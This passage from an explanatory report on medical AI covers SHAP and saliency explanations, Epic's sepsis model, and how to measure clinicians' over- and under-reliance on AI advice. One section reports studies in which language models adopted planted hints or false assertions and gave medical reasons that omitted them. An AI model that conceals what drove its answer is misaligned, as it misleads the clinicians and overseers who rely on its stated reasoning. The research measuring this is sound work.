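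φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs that does not include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The term v(S) is the prediction based only on the inputs in S, so the right-hand bracket is the change in the prediction when i is added to S. The left-hand bracket is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the inputs in S come before i when all the inputs are added one at a time in a random order. An input's Shapley value is therefore its average effect on the prediction over all possible orders.

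Suppose that a model predicts a patient's risk of death from age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. These numbers are invented:

| Inputs used | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Age alone | 16% |
| Lactate alone | 22% |
| Age and lactate | 34% |

Two inputs can be added in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half. If age comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 16%, or 6 percentage points. If it comes after lactate, it raises the risk from 22% to 34%, or 12 points. The average is 9. Lactate adds 12 points when it comes first and 18 when it comes after age, which averages 15. The two averages add up to 24 points, the difference between the baseline of 10% and the patient's 34%.

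The SHAP bar chart does not show how age and lactate interact. If they acted separately, they would add 6 and 12 points and bring the risk to 28%. The other 6 points arise only when the patient is old and also has high lactate. SHAP assigns 3 of those points to each input, so a doctor cannot tell from the chart that they depend on the combination.

Above all, the chart does not show causation. Lactate adds 15 points to the patient's predicted risk of death, but a drug that lowered lactate would not necessarily lower the actual risk by 15 points, because high lactate may only be a sign of how ill the patient is. SHAP describes how the model uses lactate, and the model has only learned which patients tended to die. For the pneumonia network, SHAP might have shown that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. That would have described the model accurately, but it would have been dangerous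 to use in deciding whom to send home.

The chart also can't show that 34% is correct. Padmanabhan and colleagues add that the explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, where a small change switches the model's answer. Doctors often want help most with these patients. Padmanabhan and colleagues also warn that the "average" patient in the data, which SHAP uses as its baseline, may not resemble a typical clinical case.

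The calculation causes further problems. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software usually fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the results. Some of the resulting combinations may be medically impossible, and the model's outputs for them mean little. The number of groups of inputs also doubles with each extra input. Epic's second sepsis model has 66 inputs, which form about 74 billion billion groups, so the software has to sample the groups or use faster methods designed for particular types of model.

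Researchers can test SHAP on a model whose workings they already know. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* did this with a regression model and concluded that SHAP did not come close to the true explanation, the model's own coefficients. The result is worrying but not conclusive, because a coefficient gives the effect of changing an input by one unit, while a SHAP value also depends on how far the patient's input is from average. The two should differ even when SHAP works perfectly, so a fair test has to convert one into the other. Chemists who use SHAP on molecules also have to ask whether it explains their models faithfully.

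### What a saliency map can and cannot reveal

To explain a model's output for an image, developers often use a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the areas that most influenced the output. A basic version calculates how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the model's score, then colours the pixels with the largest effects.

A saliency map can expose a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for an irrelevant reason. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that relied on marks specific to each hospital's X-rays instead of on the disease. If the map highlights a label in the corner of the X-ray, something is clearly wrong. A highlighted area over the lung is much harder to interpret, because the model may have detected pneumonia there or responded to a chest drain that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. Rudin objects that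 saliency maps show only which part of an image a network uses, not how it uses that part.

One way to test a saliency map's faithfulness is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers. This erases what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change drastically. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) reports that some methods passed this test, but others produced almost the same map as before. Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects in the image, so they would have looked just as convincing for a network that had learned nothing.

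Researchers can also cover the highlighted areas and check whether the prediction changes more than when they cover random areas. But an X-ray with a grey square in the middle is unlike anything in the training data, so the square itself may change the prediction.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts much of this criticism but disputes the conclusion critics draw from it. Human experts also give reasons that don't match the process that led to their judgement, and scientists learn a lot from models that are literally false. A doctor who can predict how an output would change if the inputs changed understands something useful about the system, even without knowing its inner steps. The paper also cites an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays more accurately with saliency maps than with the model's output alone.

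An explanation doesn't have to reproduce the model to be useful. The statement that lactate mattered most for a particular patient can be true even though it leaves out almost everything else, which weakens Rudin's argument that a simplified explanation must be wrong. But a doctor can't tell for which patients such a statement is true. The comparison between opaque models and human experts is also limited, because a doctor who is shown a bar chart can't question it about what it left out. Ordish and colleagues point out that people may forgive some opacity in a health professional because they can question that person further.

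### The reasoning that language models write out

Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, called a chain of thought. As with OncoFlow's reasoning steps, this text may not reflect what determined the answer. Several 2026 studies tested this on medical questions by changing the models' input and observing the effect on the answers and stated reasons.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to support each step of their reasoning with a quotation from the question. When the researchers blanked out the quoted passages one at a time, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who lost one clue would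 often give the same answer too.

Their experiment with hints is more troubling. When they added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude did in about half of cases. The explanations that didn't mention the hint gave medical reasons for an answer that the model had usually taken from it.

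A hospital record can be misleading without anyone intending it, for example when staff copy an old misdiagnosis from note to note until it looks like established history. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) studied this risk with 8,627 questions, adding either an invented piece of clinical evidence for a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was right. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the invented evidence and 49% of the time after the bare assertion. An assertion attributed to an authority swayed GPT-5.4 far more than the same assertion attributed to a patient, which had almost no effect.

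The full reasoning traces mentioned the misleading sentence that caused the error in 81% to 98% of cases. The final responses mentioned it much less often, and GPT-5.4's left out the bare assertion 87% of the time. Companies that sell the leading models usually withhold the full trace, so a doctor sees only the final response. Linzmayer and Elhadad also had another language model look for corrupted answers. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them from an open model's trace, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It never caught more than 32% from the final responses.

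A model's written reasoning can affect its answer even when it leaves out the hint that led to the error. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which a small open model had reached the wrong answer suggested by a hint without mentioning the hint. They cut each trace at various points, attached the opening part to a copy of the question without the hint, and had the model finish it 30 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model arrived at the wrong answer. The written steps therefore helped to produce the answer but did not show where the error had started. Researchers disagree about whether to call such reasoning unfaithful, but for a doctor the name matters less than the omission.

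*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found less connection between reasoning and answers. The researchers made medically meaningful changes to exam questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed. For instance, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug. On average across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer responded to 72.9% of the changes. Corrupting the written reasoning also left accuracy about the same.

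The 72.9% figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable. Good reasoning can also omit a detail that doesn't affect the answer, such as a small change in the patient's age. The 11 models were fairly small, and companies have since released much stronger models than any in these three studies.

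Even so, the results limit what a doctor can conclude from checking the reasoning steps of a system such as OncoFlow. If every step is correct, the recommendation has medical support, but the doctor still can't tell whether the model reached it for those reasons or will do so for the next patient.

### The case for relying on performance

If explanations are this unreliable, it may be better to rely only on evidence that the model works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium is still uncertain. Convincing theories about how the body works have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore puts accuracy, demonstrated in careful tests, ahead of explanation. *Interpretable machine learning for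 genomics* reports a stronger version of the argument, in which doctors are obliged to use whatever gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

The comparison with drugs is a good one, but many models don't meet the standard it sets. Companies have to test a new drug on patients, normally in randomised trials, whereas many models have only been tested on old records. A lithium tablet also contains the same substance in every hospital, but the inputs to a sepsis model depend on which tests the local doctors order and when.

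Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the position a theoretical basis in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They argue that people can be justified in believing an output without understanding how it was produced, if the process is reliable. They look for evidence of reliability in formal checks and validation, the stability of the results, the method's track record and expert judgement. They also recognise that a justified belief about a diagnosis doesn't settle what to do for the patient.

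The main difficulty with this view arises when a doctor and a model disagree. If the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, the doctor knows that the model is more reliable overall, but not whether it is wrong about this patient. Hatherley and colleagues call this the reconciliation problem. A doctor who could follow the model's reasoning might find that it had missed something obvious, such as the patient's leukaemia.

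*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanations do not solve the problem either, because people tend to fill the gaps in an explanation with whatever they would have looked for themselves. For example, a radiologist who sees a highlighted patch of lung assumes that the model noticed the same shadow. The paper recommends thorough validation instead, and treats explanations mainly as tools for developers and auditors. This seems right about saliency maps and SHAP, but it is less persuasive about interpretable models. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule by reading an interpretable model, and validation on similar records would not have revealed it.

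Members of the public may also care less about explanations than professionals assume. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days hearing from expert witnesses and deliberating. They chose between a system that explained itself fully but was less accurate than a human expert, one that was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and one that was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

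| Scenario | Jurors who chose the most accurate system, with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 33 of 36 (92%) |
| Recruiting staff | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 8 of 36 (22%) |

One group compared the kidney decision to a lottery, saying "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But most jurors wanted at least a partial explanation in the recruitment and criminal justice scenarios, and even for kidneys, 13 of the 36 thought it fairly or very important that the individual received one.

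The votes show what informed people prefer when they must choose between accuracy and explanation and know how accurate each system is. The organisers invented the accuracy levels to make the choice clear. The jurors did not have the option of an interpretable system as accurate as the opaque one, though Rudin believes such a system is usually possible. A real hospital also has to find out whether the advertised accuracy holds for its own patients.

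### What happened when hospitals tested Epic's sepsis model

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, when hundreds of American hospitals were already using it. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the research. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

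The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well such a model separates patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, while Epic had reported figures of up to 0.83.

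In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. A hospital that read only the headline figure would not have known how much the definition mattered.

Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUROC range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first model, so its worst result was slightly below chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, which might have most wanted the help. The problem extends beyond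 sepsis. TechTarget describes a Northwell Health review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients, in which no tool had an average AUROC above 0.79.

The second version of the sepsis model performed better than the first in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of 227,091 hospital visits, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The second version kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But when they set it to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Hospitals could have switched to it by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

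Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. The software scored every adult patient every 15 minutes for more than five months, but staff did not see the scores, so they could not affect anyone's care. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 for the same model under three established definitions of sepsis.

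Even the middle figure, 0.89, somewhat overstates the model's performance. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and giving most of them a low score is fairly easy. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC under the same definition was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers looked only at scores from before a doctor had ordered the first lactate test. These figures would be more useful than the overall one to a ward doctor deciding how much weight to give the score.

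### Which option suits which decision

An interpretable model is the best starting point when the inputs are facts that clinicians understand, such as age, diagnoses and blood results, and a wrong output could quickly hurt someone. The case for an interpretable model is strongest when doctors' past treatment decisions have shaped the outcomes in the training data, as they did for asthma, because a dangerous model may then pass ordinary tests. A hospital should still be willing to give up interpretability for a large and well-tested gain in accuracy. If a simple model would miss five more heart attacks in every hundred, as the logistic regression did in the MHRA's exercise, insisting on it could also lead to deaths.

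Added explanations suit people who have time to examine many outputs and can test what they find. A developer can use saliency maps on a thousand X-rays to look for shortcuts the model may have learned, then cover the suspicious marks and run the model again. During patient care, explanations are most useful when they lead to something a clinician can check, such as the tissue map in the Moorfields system or a date in the patient's notes. A chart that only ranks the inputs gives doctors little reason to accept an output they would otherwise doubt.

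Performance evidence can be enough for an opaque model if somebody can later establish the right answer, as with many scans, and if the model was tested on similar patients, with staff using it in a similar way. A hospital should normally expect a trial for a model that recommends treatments, because old records cannot show what would have happened to the same patient on another drug. For a risk score such as Epic's, the minimum is a silent test on the hospital's own patients, with separate results for the wards that will receive the alerts.

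## How to measure over-reliance and under-reliance

To learn how staff will respond to a model's output, researchers need an experiment in which staff see the output and can act on it. A silent test cannot show this because staff do not see the output.

### The basic experiment

In most studies, participants record an answer to each case, see the model's advice, and then keep their answer or change it. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor design, and used it to study advice between people before researchers applied it to AI. Some of the advice has to be wrong, since otherwise a participant who accepted all of it would appear to have perfect judgement.

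Researchers also need a right answer that doesn't depend on the model or the participants. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used pathology results to confirm cancers and two years of normal follow-up to rule them out.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) ran the basic experiment with 38 doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, played by a mannequin. For each patient, the doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation, and chose again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

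A doctor can partly follow advice about a dose, because a dose is a number. Researchers measure how far the doctor moves towards the advice with the weight of advice, which is (final − initial) / (advice − initial). If a doctor first chooses 100 ml of fluid an hour, the tool recommends 200 and the doctor settles on 150, the weight is 0.5. The weight doesn't measure whether moving towards the advice was a good idea, so researchers have to establish that separately.

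### Why trust ratings and agreement rates are not enough

Reliance is a behaviour, so asking people how much they trust the model measures it only indirectly, although it would be easier than observing what they do. People can follow advice from a source they distrust if they have nothing better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between questionnaire scores and following the advice, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in whether people followed it.

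Trust ratings can also miss a change in reliance. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants who saw explanations adopted correct advice more often than those who didn't (39% against 30%), but both groups' trust ratings averaged about 4.4 out of 7.

Agreement rates can overstate reliance. If a doctor and a model are both right about most patients, they will agree about most patients even if the doctor never sees the model's advice. Some researchers therefore use the switch rate, which is how often users change their answer after seeing the advice. This leaves out users who already agreed with the model, but it treats a switch to the wrong diagnosis the same as a switch to the right one.

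### Two rates for two kinds of error

Schemmer and colleagues instead count only the cases in which the user's first answer and the model's advice differ and one of them is right. There are four possible results:

| User's first answer | Model's advice | User's final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | User adopts right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
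| Right | Wrong | Right | User resists wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

These results give two rates:

- **Adoption rate** = cases where an initially wrong user adopts right advice / all cases where the user is initially wrong and the advice is right
- **Resistance rate** = cases where an initially right user resists wrong advice / all cases where the user is initially right and the advice is wrong

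Schemmer and colleagues call these two measures relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each.

The rates leave out cases where the user and the model agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the advice. An older approach counts these cases as over-reliance if both are wrong and the user keeps the wrong answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls this the traditional view. The advice didn't cause the user's error, but it may have reassured the user and discouraged them from checking the answer again, so a study should report such cases separately.

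A study should report the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance separately, because a combined score can improve without users getting better at spotting the model's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but participants corrected wrong advice no more often than before.

### An example with 1,000 cases

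Suppose that a user and a model each assess the same 1,000 cases, and that each case has two possible answers. These numbers are invented:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User initially right** | 620 | 80 |
| **User initially wrong** | 230 | 70 |

The user alone gets 700 right and the model alone gets 850. If the user sided with whichever was right in every disagreement, the pair would get 930. The actual result depends on the two rates:

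right answers = 620 + (230 × adoption rate) + (80 × resistance rate)

With an adoption rate of 0.6 and a resistance rate of 0.5, the pair gets 620 + 138 + 40 = 798 right. The advice has helped the user, but the model alone would have done better. At the same resistance rate, the user would have to adopt about 83% of the right advice to match the model.

Now suppose that a hospital worries about over-reliance and adds a warning that the model makes mistakes. Users become more sceptical of all its advice:

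| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Resistance rate | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Over-reliance errors | 40 | 16 |
| Under-reliance errors | 92 | 161 |
| Right answers | 798 | 753 |

A hospital that measured only over-reliance would call the warning a success, even though the pair now gets 45 fewer cases right.

The warning has barely improved the users' ability to tell good advice from bad. Without it, they followed 60% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice when they disagreed with the model. With it, they followed 30% and 20%, so the gap is still 10 percentage points. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate this ability from a general readiness to accept advice by using signal detection theory. They measure the ability as:

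d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means that the user can't tell right advice from wrong at all. The warning raises d′ only from 0.25 to 0.32. The rates in the example are plausible, since Berger and colleagues estimated an adoption rate of 34% and a resistance rate of 80% across ten real datasets, four of them medical.

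Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar distinction by asking how well someone could do while following the advice as often as the user did. Without the warning, the user followed the model in 178 of the 310 disagreements. Had the user followed it in 178 cases where it was right, the pair would have got 878 right. The pair fell 132 short of a perfect 930, 52 because the user followed the model too rarely and 80 because the user followed it in the wrong cases. Telling users how accurate the model is may help reduce the 52 errors, but to avoid the other 80 they need a way to recognise its mistakes. This calculation is simplified. The full method compares users with the best result that the available information allows, which may be well below 930.

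The example assumes that users never change their minds when the model agrees with them, so the 70 cases that both get wrong stay wrong. It also assumes that the warning doesn't affect anyone's first answer. Unlike the formula used by Berger and colleagues, it does not assume that the user and the model make their mistakes independently. If they did, both would be right in 0.70 × 0.85 × 1,000 = 595 cases, not 620. The same patients may well be difficult for both doctors and models, so a study should count the overlap directly.

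### Weighting the errors by harm

The warning could still be worthwhile if over-reliance does much more harm than under-reliance. Suppose one over-reliance error does as much harm as *w* under-reliance errors. The total harm is then 92 + 40*w* without the warning and 161 + 16*w* with it, so the warning reduces total harm if *w* is greater than 69/24, or about 2.9. That might be true if over-reliance meant giving a dangerous drug and under-reliance meant repeating a blood test.

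Over-reliance and under-reliance often harm the patient in the same way. A doctor over-relies by dropping a correct diagnosis of sepsis because the model gives a low score, and under-relies by dismissing a correct alert. In both cases, the patient's sepsis goes untreated. It therefore makes more sense to weight each error by what happens to the patient than by its type. Guo and colleagues allow for this by scoring each decision by its payoff instead of just as right or wrong.

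Participants may not weigh errors the way researchers do. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* notes that doctors usually consider a missed disease and a false alarm to differ in importance, but that the study's non-expert participants may not have done so in a simulated medical task.

### Why override rates mislead

Hospitals rarely record what staff thought before an alert appeared, so they may look instead at the override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. A model with a sensitivity of 80% raises an alert for 16 of them. If its specificity is 90%, it also raises false alarms for 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis. Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or about one in seven, are true.

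Staff who judged every alert correctly would override the 98 false alerts out of 114, an override rate of 86%. Staff who dismissed 98 alerts at random would have the same rate but would typically dismiss about 14 of the 16 true alerts. The rate also does not account for the four patients with sepsis who never set off an alert.

High override rates are common. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts, and that such systems tend to generate too many clinically inappropriate alerts. High rates can still be harmful. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter.

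An override does not always mean that the clinician rejected the alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The reason they chose most often was that they would repeat the measurement, which is a sensible way to check the alert.

To find out whether overrides were correct, a hospital has to sample both accepted and overridden alerts and establish what was wrong with each patient. The reviewers should preferably not know what the staff decided. They should also sample patients who had no alert, to find cases the model missed.

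### How the design of a study can distort the rates

Study participants often see far more wrong advice than they would at work. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. In the intensive-care simulation, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. Frequent errors give people good reason to become suspicious, so such studies may overstate how well they would reject a rare piece of wrong advice after months of good advice.

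Researchers add errors because they would otherwise learn very little about resistance. In the 1,000-case example, a participant who assessed 20 typical cases would see fewer than two in which only the user was right. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a seminar about evaluating explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly suggest including about three model errors in 20 images for one medical study, because more could quickly destroy trust. Because each participant sees so few errors, a study needs many participants.

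Sossavi and colleagues faced a similar problem with rare disease. Their 220 women had 95 cancers, whereas the researchers put the rate in ordinary screening at 0.6%. They gave each cancer less weight and each healthy breast more, until the proportions matched ordinary screening. With these weights, only about 3% of recalls would have been for cancer. Reweighting corrects the totals, but it can't show how radiologists would have behaved if cancers had been rare in the study.

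Artificial cases can make errors too easy to spot. Festor and colleagues wrote the advice themselves and made the unsafe doses extreme, which they acknowledge may overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. A slightly excessive dose would be a harder test. The participants may also be unsuitable. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Seven of the 22 used a simulated AI system.

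The doctors in the intensive-care simulation also had no time pressure. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors answering questions on obstetrics and gynaecology were 73.2% accurate without a time limit and 49.6% accurate with one. That study didn't measure reliance on advice, but it suggests that hurried users would start out wrong more often, so their final accuracy would depend more on whether they adopted correct advice. They would also have less time to check the advice.

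People who know they are being tested may take more care than usual, like the Duke doctor who became more vigilant when he or she imagined the nurses watching. They may also take less care, because no patient will suffer if they are wrong. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* acknowledges that its participants may have lacked motivation for this reason when choosing between job applicants. Since these effects work in opposite directions, researchers can't simply adjust the results for them.

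Asking people for a first answer changes the task, because it makes them think before they see the advice and may make them reluctant to change that answer. A doctor at Duke, by contrast, might get the nurse's call before forming any opinion. To check for the effect of asking first, researchers can randomly assign some participants to see the advice immediately and others to receive none, then compare the groups' accuracy on cases where the advice is right and on cases where it is wrong. This shows the average effect of the advice, but not which people changed their minds.

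Conversations with language models are even harder to fit into the basic experiment. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that an answer may be partly right, and that a model can influence the user gradually over many exchanges. They suggest, among other things, planting errors in the answers and recording whether users check them. For instance, if a model's summary of a patient's notes contained one invented allergy, researchers could see whether the doctor opened the original record and whether the allergy affected the prescription.

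## How clinicians and patients respond to right and wrong advice

Several recent trials of language models in medicine compare a group that gets sound advice with one that gets advice containing errors, or a group that has a model with one that doesn't. Such comparisons show the average effect of the advice, but usually not whose answers it changed.

### Doctors who received wrong advice from a language model

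In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors from Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could read ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case, use their ordinary reference sources, or both. Half of the doctors got correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

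| | Correct advice in all six cases | Errors in three of the six |
|---|---|---|
| **Average score for diagnostic reasoning** | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| **Cases with the right leading diagnosis** | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, where the second group would have got the leading diagnosis right about 62% of the time.

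The trial is less clear about how much of the difference is automation bias, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice. Suppose a doctor would diagnose 75% of cases correctly alone and 90% with correct advice. A doctor who received wrong advice and ignored it would still score 15 points below the comparison group, even though the advice had misled nobody. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the effect of following wrong advice from the effect of losing correct advice. The trial is a good measure of what doctors lose when a reliable model becomes unreliable, but it probably overstates the damage from following wrong advice.

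The doctors were free to ignore the recommendations, so compulsory exposure does not explain the result. Their training did not fully protect them from being misled, though the trial had no untrained group to show whether it helped. With only 22 doctors in each group, a few missing participants could change the averages, and the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 people as enrolled, six more than the paper reports.

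A 2026 trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave faulty advice to all participants. The 72 doctors, who had also had AI training, could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

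Both groups received the same wrong advice, so the doctors who saw only the recommendations must have made some avoidable mistakes. The trial doesn't show which addition helped. The benchmark figure was the same for good and bad recommendations, so it could only make doctors more or less willing to accept advice in general. The traffic light indicated which recommendations to doubt, so part of the gain may have come from having a second opinion.

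The light may also work less well outside the experiment. The researchers inserted the errors into otherwise competent advice, which may have made them easy for another model to spot. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models may make the same one because they learned from much of the same text, and the doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

### Whether experience protects against wrong advice

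The clearest figures on experience come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

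| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggested rating was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but even they were wrong more than half the time. The moderately experienced radiologists did about as well as the inexperienced ones.

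When the suggestions were right, all three groups did about equally well. That may mean the inexperienced radiologists gained the most from good advice, since one would expect them to do worse than their seniors without it. But there are no figures here for unaided reading, only for reading with right or wrong suggestions, so this can't be confirmed. The choice between neighbouring categories on the scale can also be a matter of judgement. A suggestion may have moved some radiologists from one defensible rating to another, which is less alarming than persuading them to ignore an obvious tumour.

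*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. It reports that correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while incorrect support reduced accuracy to below the baseline. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because anyone who is right more than 10% of the time cannot become ten times as likely to be right. On that reading, someone with an even chance of being right alone would be right about 91% of the time with correct support. The fall below the baseline is more important because it shows that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice, which Qazi and colleagues' design could not establish.

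According to the same review, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect outputs more often, and people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify. These may be partly the same effect, because a junior radiologist has to work harder than a senior one to check the same mammogram and so saves more effort by accepting the suggestion.

Doctors accepted incorrect advice from machines long before language models existed. Many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines print an automatic interpretation beside the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted incorrect automatic diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs that control the rhythm or prevent clots. The review also cites an experiment in which incorrect alerts from prescribing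 software led to more prescribing errors overall.

The clinicians in the ECG study evidently rejected about three-quarters of the wrong readings, a much better result than that of Dratsch's radiologists. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but wrong ECG readings may be easier to catch because a doctor can check the tracing and feel the patient's pulse, while a radiologist who doubts a mammogram rating can only look again at the same ambiguous image.

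### Doctors who gained little from a better model

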